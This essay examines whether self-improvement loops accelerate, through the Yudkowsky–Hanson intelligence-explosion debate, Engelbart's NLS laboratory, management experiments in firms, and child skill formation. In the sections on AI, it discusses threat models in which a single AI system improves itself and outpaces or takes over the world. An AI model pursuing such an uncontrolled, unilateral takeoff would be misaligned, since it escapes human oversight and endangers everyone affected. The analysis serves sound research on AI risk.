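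Yudkowsky also had a historical argument for expecting a result far from the threshold. If unchanging brains produced exponential growth in knowledge, he argued, then brains that improve along with the knowledge should produce much faster growth. But the number of brains was also growing, and Yudkowsky granted that population may have played a role. If Jones is right, modern growth would have slowed without a rising number of researchers, so the knowledge loop on its own was below the threshold. Letting knowledge improve the thinkers as well would strengthen the loop, but we can't tell from history whether that would be enough to reach the threshold.

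Chollet drew the opposite conclusion from the same history. In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), he observed that the number of scientists had grown exponentially for centuries while science advanced at a roughly constant pace. He judged that physics progressed no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the fifty years before.

To explain this, he simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random importance and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrived in turn, and each chose the most valuable set of remaining discoveries that their limited effort allowed. On average, the first contributed 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet then described an AI whose discoveries speed up its later research but lose value by a fixed factor each time. Its rate of progress falls towards zero because there is a limit to the total it can ever learn.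 This is the workshop's chain of gains with k below 1. The AI stagnates because Chollet assumed that discoveries lose value so quickly. He described the model as something from "a random blog" and had no data to test it.

The 2017 essay extended the claim to other systems that already improve themselves, including military empires, personal investments and robots that make robots. According to the essay, such systems tend to progress linearly or along an S-shaped curve. Yudkowsky replied for MIRI that any graph of world economic output refutes this. He agreed that recent scientific progress had been roughly linear but blamed human bureaucracy, which he didn't expect to find inside a single AI.

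Neither example is a clean test. World output grew while the number of workers and machines also grew, so we can't tell from it what a loop does with fixed inputs. Progress in physics has no agreed unit, so calling it linear means little. Chollet observed that exponentially more scientists produced only steady progress. This would be strong evidence of a weak loop if someone could measure the progress, but he relied mostly on a general impression.

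### Brains and nuclear piles

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) restated the problem in terms of investment. An AI can use its mental work to get more hardware, faster hardware or better algorithms, all of which let it do more mental work. Yudkowsky called the gains "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and asked whether they are large enough to sustain the process.

He illustrated the threshold with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Enrico Fermi's team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite in steps. After every pull but the last, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. After the last, it kept rising and doubled every two minutes, because each neutron now led on average to 1.0006 new ones. The doubling was that slow only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons appeared after a delay, and the reaction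 couldn't sustain itself without them. If each neutron had led on average to 1.0006 immediate ones, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky sketched three possibilities for AI. In an "intelligence fizzle", each further gain in performance requires exponentially more computing, so millions of copies of a brilliant mathematician achieve little more than one copy does. In an "intelligence combustion", AI gradually speeds up the whole world economy, and no single system matters much. In an "intelligence explosion", one system uses its gains to improve itself further within minutes or days, without waiting for a new chip factory.

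Yudkowsky's main evidence against a fizzle was the evolution of human ancestors. The human brain is only about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex six times. That modest increase took us from stone tools to science. Nor did each advance take far longer than the last, as one would expect if better brains were getting exponentially harder to find. By his account, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. (He called this comparison "incredibly oversimplified".)

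In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky also argued from the growth of brains. A larger brain needs more food, so natural selection favours one only if the benefit of the extra tissue outweighs that need. Because brains kept growing for millions of years, he concluded that the benefit of additional brain tissue must have been rising, presumably because evolution was also improving how brains worked.

If this is right, it is evidence against the idea that the search for better minds becomes prohibitively difficult somewhere below the human level, but much weaker evidence about what happens above it. Yudkowsky pointed out that natural selection isn't recursive, so the fossil record can show whether a search had diminishing returns but not how a recursive process would behave. The evidence is also subject to a selection effect, because any species that can ask this question must descend from a line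 in which the search succeeded.

Hanson disputes how much of human success was due to better brains. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduces fifteen objections from Hanson's book. Hanson argues that human and primate brains differ only modestly, and that humans pulled ahead mainly because they could share what they learned. There may be a threshold below which a species loses ideas faster than it gains them, while a species slightly better at sharing can accumulate culture indefinitely. A small change in the brain could then have enormous effects without implying high returns on further changes. Computers can already copy and share information almost perfectly, so AI may have no similar threshold left to cross.

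### Great insights or many small ones

A sudden, local explosion, where one AI leaves the rest of the world behind, also requires that a small group or the AI itself be able to find a few changes to the AI's architecture that make it much smarter.

Hanson disagrees with this view of intelligence. He compares brains to cities and ecosystems, where the overall plan matters less than "a mass of capable detail". He argues that in sixty years of AI research, high-level architecture made only a modest difference to performance, and algorithmic progress seemed to follow hardware progress. During the 2008 debate he gave the example of Engelbart's team, whose good ideas weren't enough without thousands of smaller insights from a large community of toolmakers and users. If AI is like this, a lone system would have to reproduce the work of that whole community before it could far outpace everyone else.

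Yudkowsky replied that people overlook how much the basic design of a mind contributes because they can't observe their own. He wrote that four chimpanzees don't equal one human, and that ten programmers with a year's experience each can't replace one with ten years' experience. He also took the small anatomical difference between chimpanzees and humans as weak evidence that a mind can become far more powerful when it gains one last missing part. AlphaGo Zero is some evidence for his view, since it beat its predecessor with a simpler design. But building a better Go player is a much narrower problem than building a better researcher.

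The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected to the last-gear idea in a 2018 essay. He argued that someone will build an AI that is mediocre at improving itself before anyone builds one that is excellent at it. Many groups will already be using mediocre systems to speed up their research, so the first excellent system will start only slightly ahead. Christiano also doubted the comparison with chimpanzees. Evolution hadn't been selecting them for science or technology, so a change in what it favoured could make those abilities jump suddenly. AI developers aim for useful abilities from the start, so their progress should be more gradual. He still expected growth to become extremely fast, with world output doubling over four years before it first doubled in one.

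Yudkowsky's example of the nuclear pile is a possible answer, because smooth changes to its parts abruptly changed how the whole pile behaved. After the control rod was moved a few inches, the neutron count kept climbing instead of leveling off. But k was barely above 1, so the count rose slowly enough for Fermi's team to watch it for 28 minutes and then shut the pile down. If AI's ability to improve itself rises gradually, Christiano's order of events seems more likely. A sudden supply of hardware, or a rare insight that makes many problems easier at once, could still let AI skip the slow stage.

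In 2022, Hanson reviewed the debate in *Foom Update* and saw nothing in recent events to make a sudden explosion more likely. He wrote that the impressive new AI systems had simple architectures, learned from enormous amounts of data and had done "basically zero self-reflection or self-improvement". The best were not much better than their closest rivals. He acknowledged that architecture seemed to matter substantially for performance, though no more than it had for earlier systems. He still thought advanced AI was a long way off.

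The remark about self-improvement is out of date. By August 2026, Ord could point to AI systems that helped write the code for new ones and ran experiments to improve them, and leading companies spoke of giving AI systems more and more of the work of designing their successors. People still take part in this work, and it is closer to Christiano's mediocre self-improvers than to Yudkowsky's lone program rewriting its own algorithms.

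## What happened to a team that built tools for building tools?

Hanson opened his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky by asking readers to judge, as a venture capitalist would, the business plan of an imaginary company called UberTool. UberTool has identified a set of tools that help improve one another, and it plans to spend millions improving them. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep its main improvements and use them to make its own toolmakers more productive. It plans to continue until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. A payoff that large might justify investing even if the chance of success were tiny, so Hanson asked what would convince anyone that UberTool had even a tiny chance.

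In Hanson's terms, one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first when they improve the second. In the furniture workshop, the toolmakers might use a saw to make a better clamp, the clamp to make a better workbench, and the workbench to make a better saw. Hanson expects especially quick progress when such a cycle has few steps and each tool helps the next a lot. But these bursts of progress usually end soon. By his count, no more than three in human history had effects large and lasting enough to substantially change the world economy's growth rate. He seems to mean the arrival of humans, farming and industry.

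The count makes UberTool look like a poor investment, but we can't calculate a probability from it without knowing how many bursts began, and Hanson doesn't list the ones that ran out. Farming and industry are also awkward comparisons for a secretive company. Hanson observed that the gains from both were spread over many competitors, mainly, he thought, because information leaked.

So he looked for a real team that had tried something similar. The closest he knew of was Engelbart's.

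### The laboratory

Engelbart chose his life's work soon after getting engaged, in December 1950. As Rheingold (1985) tells it, he reckoned he had about five and a half million working minutes left and wanted to spend them on whatever would help humankind most. He decided that the world's problems were becoming too complex and urgent for existing methods of solving them, and that computers with screens could help people think. At the time, even programmers had to hand over a box of punched cards and wait for an answer. When Engelbart applied to the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in 1957, an interviewer who knew him from university advised him not to tell anyone else about his idea, because it would sound too crazy.

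Engelbart's 1962 plan began with computer programmers. A group of four to six would build tools that made them better at programming, and use those tools to build the next ones. He called this "bootstrapping". He thought real gains would be obvious without sophisticated measurement, and recommended bringing in more science only if no gains had appeared after about a year.

Engelbart had trouble finding money. In *Workstation History and the Augmented Knowledge Workshop* (1986), he recalls that one agency turned him down because Palo Alto was too far from the centres of computer expertise for him to hire good programmers. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) began funding the work in 1963, and NASA and the Air Force later helped fund it.

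The team developed the mouse in 1965 while comparing ways to point at things on a screen. By 1966 its programmers were writing, maintaining and documenting all their source code inside the system they were building, which they called NLS, for "oN-Line System", so each improvement to NLS changed the tool they used to make the next one.

In December 1968, Engelbart showed NLS to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. For 90 minutes he edited text, followed links between documents and talked by video to colleagues at the laboratory 30 miles away. The team had leased two video links and parked a truck with relay dishes on a mountain. Engelbart later called the event "a considerable gamble, possibly an outright misuse of research funding". The demonstration succeeded, and Charles Irby, who later worked for him, remembered the audience as "totally enthralled".

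### How the team came apart

The next step was to find users outside the laboratory. In 1967 Engelbart had volunteered to run an information centre for the ARPANET, the computer network that preceded the internet, which displeased his staff. Bardini and Friedewald (2002), in *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory*, explain that he saw the network's users as the next group to take up NLS, while most of them wanted at most a library. The team built an advanced mail system and a permanent archive of its discussions, which collected more than 30,000 entries in five years. Nobody outside the laboratory adopted either. Simpler mail programs were already available and were good enough.

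In January 1972 Richard Watson, a staff member, wrote that people at a network meeting had regarded the laboratory as "somewhat of a joke". Part of the problem, he said the following year, was that the staff tended to see the network's needs in terms of what NLS could do, and so sometimes failed to meet its actual needs. They were also trying to run a reliable service on a system that their own research kept changing.

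Several of the people who had built NLS had already left, in 1970 and 1971, for PARC, Xerox's new research centre in Palo Alto. Researchers there reworked Engelbart's ideas to make them easier to use. They kept the mouse but combined it with an ordinary keyboard, whereas Engelbart had wanted people to learn a special keyset played with five fingers, like chords on a piano.

Engelbart also tried to improve the team itself, which was probably the nearest he came to the C work he later described. In 1972 he divided the staff into four groups and required each to meet for at least two hours a week. Many used the meetings to complain about unclear goals and about Engelbart, who they said developed ideas alone and then surprised everyone with them. A consultant found a clash of values that few people in the laboratory acknowledged. Some of the staff then took a self-help course called Erhard Seminars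 Training, which divided the staff further. Bardini and Friedewald see this episode as the start of the laboratory's collapse, although part of their account relies on a fictionalised memoir.

Accounts differ on when Engelbart lost his funding. According to Hanson, he lost most of it in the early 1970s. Bardini and Friedewald write that ARPA stopped paying in 1974. Engelbart remembered significant support from ARPA and the Air Force until 1977, but from 1974 more and more of it was for work other organisations wanted, and progress on his own programme "virtually stopped". SRI sold the business to Tymshare, a computer services company, in 1977.

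### Why didn't the tools take off?

In *Friendly Teams*, one of his posts from the 2008 debate, Hanson argued that Engelbart's team lacked the thousands of small insights that come from a large community. He didn't think Engelbart had missed some crucial idea, and doubted that a trip through time to see modern software would have made much difference. The ARPANET users could have shown the team what was wrong with NLS for ordinary work, but few of them used it, which fits Hanson's explanation well.

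Yudkowsky answered in a post called "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". He began with the people on the team. Suppose Engelbart had overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing consists of struggling with a typewriter. A word processor that he expected to make writers 20 percent more productive would then make them only 2 percent more productive. The software helps people type and rearrange their ideas, but it can't rewire the parts of the brain that come up with them. A team can therefore get a lot more done and still be hardly any better at inventing its next tool. (Yudkowsky admitted that he was reading heavily between the lines of a single paper when he attributed this mistake to Engelbart.)

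He then considered how much of a team's progress comes from the team itself. If a team makes 1 percent of the progress it uses, a 50 percent improvement in its own productivity speeds up the total by 0.5 percent. The k in the chain of gains shrinks in the same proportion. If k would be 2 for a team that did everything itself, it is 0.02 for a team that does 1 percent, and the gains die out almost at once.

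The 1 percent is an illustration, and for software it is surely too low. Engelbart's staff wrote NLS themselves, along with compilers to translate their code, and built their own display system. For hardware it may be about right, because the team still had to buy its computers from outside. Their 1963 computer had a memory of some 8,000 words of 12 bits each. *A Research Center for Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart and English, 1968) describes a machine with about 65,000 words of 24 bits, or sixteen times as much memory. Larger grants paid for some of that increase.

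Yudkowsky also compared the team with everyone else. Suppose the outside world has a thousand times as many brains, and the team's tools bring a gain of 50 percent, which leads to further gains of 10 percent and then 1 percent. The team is then about 67 percent more productive, which is excellent for a company but far too little to outpace everyone else. He doubted that the loop would have sustained itself even if Engelbart had made his own chips and electricity.

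### What the two explanations imply for AI

Both men think Engelbart's team was too small a part of the process of improving computers. They disagree about whether an AI would be in the same position.

Hanson ended his post by asking why anyone should expect a small team of AI minds to take over the world if UberTool couldn't. He saw no reason why early successes should help an AI win later ones any more than they help a human team that builds tools. If he is right, the leading AI developers should stay fairly close together, because each depends on the others' discoveries and on a large community of users.

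Yudkowsky thought an AI could escape both of Engelbart's limits by changing how it thinks and by taking over more and more of the intellectual work that a human team leaves to outsiders. Each gain would then improve more of what the AI depends on, so a small lead could grow. His extreme example was a race between simulated human researchers who think ten thousand times as fast as ordinary people. A rival who got an improvement fifty minutes late would be nearly a year of research behind. Yudkowsky didn't expect the future to look like this, but used the example to explain why a race becomes less stable as competitors do more of their suppliers' work themselves.

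The two explanations predict much the same thing as long as an AI company buys its chips and gets most of its ideas from others. Their predictions differ once AI can replace the outside contributors. Many copies of a capable AI might then produce Hanson's thousands of small insights without outside help. That would weaken his argument considerably, unless many of those insights come only from people who use a tool for their own work.

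### Money, adoption or recursion?

Lack of money better explains how the laboratory ended than why its tools were never widely adopted. By Engelbart's count, the staff grew from about 18 in 1969 to about 45 in 1976, though Bardini and Friedewald put the 1969 figure at about 30. Several of the most important people left years before the sponsors withdrew.

The failure to win users came earlier and probably did more damage. Bardini and Friedewald conclude that the team kept working with an outdated picture of its users. This would have hurt the sponsors' confidence, and it cut the laboratory off from improvements users might have suggested.

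But neither problem explains the lack of a takeoff from 1966 to 1970, when a talented team with steady funding did its own programming with its own tools. Hanson's impression was that the tools didn't make the team radically productive, even at improving the tools. In 1970, though, the team moved NLS to a new kind of computer, writing the new version with the old one and sending it over the network to a machine in Utah for testing. Engelbart remembered the move as remarkably quick and gave NLS part of the credit, so gains did feed back into toolmaking. But to compound, the gains would have had to make each later job quicker still, and there is no sign of that in either history. Weak feedback therefore seems the best explanation for the lack of a takeoff, and poor adoption for the loss of support.

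We can't tell from one case how weak the loop was. Between 1964 and 1970 the team ran versions of its system on four successive computers. If each version was one round of gains, four rounds are too few to tell a k of 0.9 from a k of 1.1 without careful measurement, as in the workshop. But if the first round added 10 percentage points to the team's productivity, a k of 3 would have brought the total to 400 points, and the staff would surely have noticed. The case is therefore evidence against a very strong loop, but not against one slightly above the threshold that had too little time to produce large gains. Engelbart had expected the largest gains to come only after a few generations of new tools and working methods.

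Engelbart also never tried to run his laboratory like UberTool. He wanted other people to use NLS, and for years he lent out copies of the film of his demonstration. His experience is therefore little evidence of what a secretive company could achieve. It does show that a team can foresee much of modern computing, build it early and use it every day, and still see most of the benefit go to others. The mouse spread around the world in other companies' products. When one of the two historians met him in the early 1990s, Engelbart was working from two offices that Logitech, a leading mouse manufacturer, had given him.

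## Do firms that improve how they improve pull away from the rest?

Engelbart's laboratory is a single case, and little about it was measured. Manufacturers have made much larger efforts to get better at improving, and some kept careful records. If gains in the ability to improve compounded strongly, a company that started early should now be far ahead of its competitors, and its lead should grow every year.

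### Capabilities that build capabilities

Business researchers sort a firm's abilities into levels much like Engelbart's A, B and C. Winter (2003), in *Understanding Dynamic Capabilities*, calls the first level "zero-level" capabilities and the second "dynamic" capabilities, with higher levels above them.

Collis (1994), in *How Valuable are Organizational Capabilities?*, pointed out that a firm that leads because of one capability can always be overtaken by a rival with a higher-level one. Suppose the workshop leads its market because it has the best jigs. A rival that is better at developing jigs can overtake it, and another that is better at learning how to develop them can overtake both. Collis concluded that researchers would never find an ultimate source of lasting advantage, and that the value of a capability depends on its circumstances.

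Winter explains why many firms don't go as far as they can in improving how they improve. He defines a capability as a regular pattern of activity, such as a permanent product development team, and it is usually expensive to create and maintain. Firms can instead deal with problems as they come up, which he calls "ad hoc problem solving". If the woman at the test bench costs the workshop $50,000 a year and saves it $5,000 on each new jig, employing her saves money only if the workshop needs more than ten new jigs a year. If it needs only three, ad hoc problem solving is cheaper.

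A reader commenting on *A Few Background Posts by Robin Hanson* observed that finding a productivity improvement costs the same whatever the firm's size, but a larger firm can use it in more places. The reader expected a company like UberTool to fail because it would invest too much in productivity while it was still too small to benefit.

### An experiment in Indian mills

The best evidence on the effects of better management comes from a randomised trial near Mumbai, which Bloom, Eifert and colleagues describe in *Does Management Matter?* (2013). The trial covered 28 plants belonging to 17 family firms, which wove cotton cloth and had about 270 employees each. Consultants spent a month in each experimental plant, compared its management with 38 practices standard in richer countries, and recommended changes. In the treatment plants, they stayed another four months to help make them.

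Many of the practices were ways of noticing and fixing problems. Before the trial, 93 percent of the treatment plants recorded quality defects, but only 29 percent monitored them daily or by type, and none had a standard way of acting on the records.

The treatment plants raised their use of the practices by 38 percentage points, and the control plants by 12. Productivity in the treatment plants rose by 17 percent in the first year, and the researchers estimated that annual profit rose by about $325,000 per plant. The Innovation Growth Lab puts the normal price of the consulting at around $250,000, which the added profit would have covered in about nine months.

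In 2017 the team went back to see whether the plants had kept improving. One theory, which the researchers call the "Toyota way", predicted that they would. A plant that measures its work keeps finding things to fix, and each new practice makes the next one cheaper to add. For example, a mill can't manage its stock of yarn scientifically until it records all the yarn that comes in and goes out. Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2018), in *Do Management Interventions Last?*, report how many of the practices the plants were using:

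| | 2008 | 2011 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment plants | 25% | 60% | 46% |
| Control plants | 28% | 40% | 32% |

Every treatment plant improved between 2008 and 2011, then slipped back between 2011 and 2017. A change of plant manager accounted for more than half of the practices these plants dropped. Across all the plants, some practices also lapsed because the directors were busy with other things. Daily meetings about quality defects were among the most likely to disappear, while preventive maintenance survived wherever a plant had adopted it. Plants that dropped the meetings lost part of the feedback loop, because the meetings were one way to find the next improvement.

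The benefits lasted better than the practices. Adjusted for the plants' starting points, the gap in practices was about 20 percentage points in both 2011 and 2017. By 2017 the treated firms ran 51 percent more looms per employee than the control firms, from which the researchers estimated that labour productivity was 35 percent higher. The lead in looms per employee seemed to be growing, but with only 17 firms the researchers couldn't rule out that it had stayed the same. The treated firms had also hired more consultants on their own initiative and adopted more marketing practices, which the trial hadn't covered.

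One round of improvement led the firms to look for more, so there was some feedback, but it was too weak to keep the practices from decaying. This is consistent with a k well below 1.

Bloom's trial can't show how fast firms in general improve. In the comments under Hanson's *Foom Update*, one participant took the large benefits from the trial's consultants as a sign that companies hadn't made much progress over time. Another rightly replied that this doesn't follow.

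 The mills were a long way behind the best practice of 2008, but that doesn't show how quickly best practice was advancing.

### Defects that halve on schedule

In 1984 Arthur Schneiderman, an engineer and manager, brought a chart home from a circuit-board factory in Japan. As he recalls in *Origin of Schneiderman's Half-life Method*, a team there had started with about two soldering defects per board and cut them by a factor of more than 10,000 in five years. When he redrew the chart on a logarithmic scale, the first three years fell on a straight line, with defects halving every 3.6 months.

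After defects had halved more than seven times, progress slowed to one halving about every eight months. Most of the remaining defects came from the design of the boards, which the manufacturing team didn't control, so the team had to bring in the designers.

Schneiderman went on to run quality improvement at Analog Devices, an American chipmaker. Its chief executive, Ray Stata, wrote in *Organizational Learning* (1989) that half-lives usually fell between six and twelve months across a wide range of problems. To reduce late shipments, for example, a team listed the causes, found that a few accounted for half the delays, removed those, and started again with the rest. The time each round took depended largely on how complex and bureaucratic the organisation was.

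A constant half-life means steady progress. The half-life would shorten if a team's skill at improving grew faster than its problems got harder, but in Schneiderman's first case it lengthened. The team may still have become more skilled and used the extra skill on causes that were harder to find.

Each halving also saves half as much as the one before. Going from two defects per board to one saves one repair per board, and the next halving saves half a repair. Measured in money saved on repairs, this is the workshop's chain of gains with a k of 0.5.

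For the same reason, a firm that learns faster can pull ahead for a while without staying far ahead. Suppose two firms both have 1,000 defects per million parts, and one halves them every six months while the other halves them every year. After a year they have 250 and 500. After five years they have about 1 and 31. The slower firm has 32 times as many defects, but few customers will notice a difference of 30 in a million.

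Analog set five-year goals that assumed defects would halve every nine to twelve months, which would cut them by a factor of between 32 and about 100. *Unanticipated Side Effects of Successful Quality Programs* (Sterman, Repenning and Kofman, 1997) reports that the programme succeeded in the factory, where the yield of usable chips doubled, production time halved and defects fell by a factor of ten, but that the company's financial performance got worse.

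The researchers used a detailed simulation of the company to find out why. Manufacturing had improved faster than the rest of the business could make use of the gains, which left Analog with excess capacity. This strained its finances and led to pressure for layoffs, which weakened the staff's commitment to further improvement.

### When the loop runs backwards

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on more than a dozen case studies to give a more general explanation of why improvement programmes fail. An hour spent on better methods instead of ordinary work produces nothing at first, but it can make every later hour more productive. Once the methods improve, staff meet their targets in less time and can spend the time they save on further improvement. Repenning and Sterman call this the reinvestment loop.

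Compounding can also run in reverse, because methods decay without upkeep as machines wear out and procedures go out of date. Suppose each person in a workshop works 40 hours a week and needs 36 of them to fill orders. Their methods lose 2 percent of their effectiveness a month, and each weekly hour spent on improvement restores half a percent a month. The remaining four hours a week are just enough to hold steady.

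Now a rush of orders takes away one of those four hours for three months. The methods get slightly worse each month, so the ordinary orders take longer and leave even less time for improvement. When the rush ends, the staff need about 36.6 hours for the orders that used to take 36. The remaining 3.4 hours are too few to maintain the methods, so the decline continues. If the staff had instead gained an hour during a quiet season, the same loop would have made their methods better.

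Managers often don't notice the decline, because skipping maintenance or training raises output at once and does its damage later. In one of Repenning and Sterman's examples, managers demand six more hours of productive work a week from each employee. The employees find two by cutting breaks and the other four by giving up improvement work. The managers see the extra six hours and conclude that people had been slacking, so they apply more pressure the next time. In most of the companies studied, this vicious cycle prevented improvement programmes from getting started.

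The chemical company Du Pont found in 1991 that, relative to the value of its plants, it spent 10 to 30 percent more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, while its equipment ran 10 to 15 percent less of the time. Mechanics were too busy repairing breakdowns to prevent them. A team built a game in which employees ran a simulated plant and saw that planned maintenance makes results worse before they improve. In plants that adopted the programme, the time between pump failures rose by 12 percent with each doubling of operating experience, compared with 5 percent in 23 similar plants that didn't.

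An oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, used the same game. Its maintenance costs increased 30 percent in the first six months, but the average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58. One team spent two weeks and $5,000 to stop burning off butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. Its members had known how to do this for eight years but hadn't believed they had the time.

These gains were striking, but much of the benefit came from escaping a trap. At Du Pont, each further 12 percent gain took twice as much additional experience as the one before, so progress slowed even in the successful plants. Company-wide job cuts then took people away from the programme.

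The reinvestment loop also has a limit when it runs upwards, because the workshop's staff can't spend more than 40 hours a week on improvement, however good their tools get. In the example, their methods would improve by at most 18 percent a month, and would reach that rate only if improvements never got harder to find. To speed up further, the workshop would have to hire more staff.

### How far ahead did Toyota get?

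Toyota is the strongest case for sustained improvement. It spent decades teaching its workers to stop the line when something went wrong, trace the cause and change the standard procedure. Stata pointed out that Japanese carmakers learned faster than American ones although they had built far fewer cars, so their lead can't have come from experience alone.

In *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990), James Womack, Daniel Jones and Daniel Roos compared two car assembly plants in 1986. Toyota's plant at Takaoka needed 16 hours of labour per car, and General Motors' plant at Framingham needed 31 for comparable work. Toyota's cars also had about a third as many assembly defects. This is a very large advantage in a competitive industry, but Toyota was ahead by only a factor of two or three after more than thirty years of work on its production system.

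Much of Toyota's method could also be taught. Toyota and General Motors jointly reopened a closed GM factory in California with many of its former workers, and by 1987 the factory needed 19 hours per car. Toyota went on to become the world's largest carmaker, but it sells only about one in nine new vehicles.

In the review *What Determines Productivity?* (2011), the economist Chad Syverson reports that even within narrow American industries, a factory at the 90th percentile of productivity typically makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th percentile. In China and India, the ratio is more than five.

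These gaps persist, but they don't usually compound. According to Syverson, a factory that is ahead of its industry one year typically keeps 60 to 80 percent of its lead the next. Even at 80 percent, it loses half its lead in about three years and nine-tenths in about ten. If leads compounded, the figure would be above 100 percent. This is an average over many factories, so a few could still be pulling away, but they would have to be rare.

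### Why the best firms don't take over

Imitation is the usual explanation. It can work well when the leading firm helps, as at the California factory, but it can be slow without help. Hardly any practices spread from the treated Indian firms to the other firms in the trial, even though the improvements were profitable and many of the practices were simple.

The leaders' own limits may therefore matter more. A firm that depends on one good plant manager can lose much of its advantage when that person leaves. The directors of the Indian firms all came from the owning families and had limited time. Bloom and Eifert's team thought this was why well-run firms hadn't grown enough to drive the badly run ones out of business. Demand can also be a limit, as it was at Analog, where factories improved faster than sales.

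The essayist Gwern Branwen adds a reason from biology in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*. Natural selection can build up small advantages because organisms copy themselves accurately. A successful company can't copy itself this way because its way of working exists largely in the habits and relationships of particular people, so a new branch or spin-off inherits only part of it. Markets remove some bad companies, but they don't produce accurate copies of the good ones that further selection could improve.

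The Indian trial partly supports this. Treated firms copied the new practices to plants where the consultants hadn't worked, and by 2017 those plants used about as many of the practices as the original treatment plants. So companies can copy written routines between plants under the same directors. But the copying took years, and the original plants were getting worse in the meantime. Fast-food chains copy their restaurants more quickly, mainly because they keep the work simple enough to write down.

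### Which limits apply to AI developers?

An AI developer can copy a trained model exactly, run many copies at once and keep the original indefinitely. The model's skills aren't lost when an employee leaves, and an improved version can replace every copy within hours. Branwen's limit therefore applies only to the company around the AI systems, for as long as people there choose the research, judge the results and know why earlier attempts failed.

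The workshop's staff could never put more than 40 hours a week into improvement, but an AI developer whose software becomes more efficient can run more automated researchers on the same hardware. The reader who expected UberTool to fail thought an AI might do better because it could grow while it improved, and because a process without people might have many easy improvements that nobody had looked for.

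AI developers still have to choose between working and improving, because a chip that is answering customers' questions can't run an experiment at the same time. A developer under commercial pressure could therefore neglect research much as Du Pont neglected maintenance. But the trade-off is less severe than it was for Du Pont's mechanics, because serving customers also brings in money for more chips.

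Imitation is probably the most important limit that AI developers share with other firms. Ben Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* examines it with a model of an AI project that divides its effort between improving its own software and earning money to buy hardware. If the two contribute equally to the project's intelligence, it should spend half its effort on each. In this model, a project that buys its hardware from outside can still have runaway growth if the combined returns to software and hardware are high enough. But Hoffman assumes that the project's purchases don't drive up the price of hardware, which is doubtful for a buyer large enough to outgrow all others.

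Hoffman finds that whether one project wins depends more on whether developers share their algorithms. If they share or license them, anyone with enough money can assemble an AI as good as the best, so a single winner is unlikely. If they keep them secret, the leader could at some point be far more capable than its nearest rival. Its lead would last only until competitors found the same methods themselves, hired people who knew them or worked them out from its products.

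## Do people who become better learners go on to learn ever faster?

When a worker leaves a firm, the firm loses her skills but she keeps them. Someone who learns to read can then learn history or carpentry from books, and each subject may make another easier to learn. If this effect is strong enough, people who get ahead early should pull further ahead every year.

### Skills that produce skills

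Cunha and Heckman (2007), in *The Technology of Skill Formation*, make the best-known case for compounding in people. They treat childhood as a series of stages, with the skills from one stage feeding into the next:

θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, Iₜ, h)

Here θₜ (theta) stands for the child's skills at stage t, Iₜ for what parents and teachers invest in the child at that stage, and h for the parents' abilities and education. The function f turns these into the child's skills at the next stage and can differ between early and late childhood.

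The two economists give f a property they call self-productivity, which means that more skill now leads to more skill later, even with the same teaching. For example, a child who feels secure explores more and so learns more. They add dynamic complementarity, which means that more skill now also makes later teaching more effective. A child who can count gets more out of a lesson on addition than a child who can't.

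Both properties can hold without acceleration. If a 10 percent lead in skill at one stage produces only a 5 percent lead at the next, skill is self-productive, but the lead shrinks, as the gains did in the workshop example with a k of 0.5.

Cunha, Heckman and Schennach (2010), in *Estimating the Technology of Cognitive and Noncognitive Skill Formation*, put numbers on the model with data from an American survey that followed children from birth to about age 14. A test score has no natural unit, so they scaled skills by how well they predicted the years of schooling a person completed. Each step in their model covers about two years. These are their estimates for cognitive skills:

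| | Birth to ages 5–6 | Ages 5–6 to 13–14 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the child's current cognitive skills | 0.485 | 0.884 |
| Weight of parental investment | 0.261 | 0.044 |
| Elasticity of substitution | 2.41 | 0.45 |

When the inputs are at similar levels, the weights act as elasticities, so a child who is 1 percent ahead at age six would be 0.884 percent ahead two years later and about 0.6 percent ahead at 14. Earlier leads fade faster, with less than a quarter of a lead at ages one to two left by ages five to six. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, and when it is below one, the scarcer input limits the result. Parents can therefore make up for weak cognitive skills fairly easily before age six, but only with difficulty afterwards.

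We can't use these estimates to test whether skill ever accelerates, because the economists assumed that the weights add up to one. A 1 percent gain in a child's skills can then never produce more than a 1 percent gain at the next stage. Even if parents raised their investment in step with the child's progress, the next gain would be less than 1 percent because the parents' own skills would stay the same. We can, however, use the estimates to gauge how slowly a lead might fade.

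Cunha and Heckman also simulated the effects of different programmes on children whose mothers were in the bottom tenth for skills. Without a programme, 41 percent of these children finished high school. A preschool programme raised this to 66 percent. A programme for teenagers raised it to 64 percent but cost over a third more, and spreading that larger budget over the whole of childhood raised it to 91 percent. However, the model used in the simulation already includes complementarity, so the result still needs to be tested on real children.

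In *Reducing Inequality Through Dynamic Complementarity*, Johnson and Jackson (2019) studied Americans born between 1950 and 1976. The federal government was introducing Head Start, a preschool programme for poor children, county by county, and courts were ordering states, at different times, to change how they funded schools. The two policies were largely independent of each other, so Johnson and Jackson could compare children who had benefited from both, one or neither.

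Where school spending rose by 10 percent, a typical Head Start centre added 0.59 years to poor children's education and 17 percent to their adult wages. Where spending fell by 10 percent, the effects of Head Start were too small to distinguish from zero. A 10 percent rise in school spending also raised later earnings by about 21 percent for poor children who had attended Head Start, but did little for those who had not. The benefit probably came through the children's own skills, because Head Start made no difference to what better-off children gained from school spending.

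This is good evidence that two rounds of teaching can have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. But other people funded each round, and nobody has shown that these children would have kept pulling ahead without that outside help.

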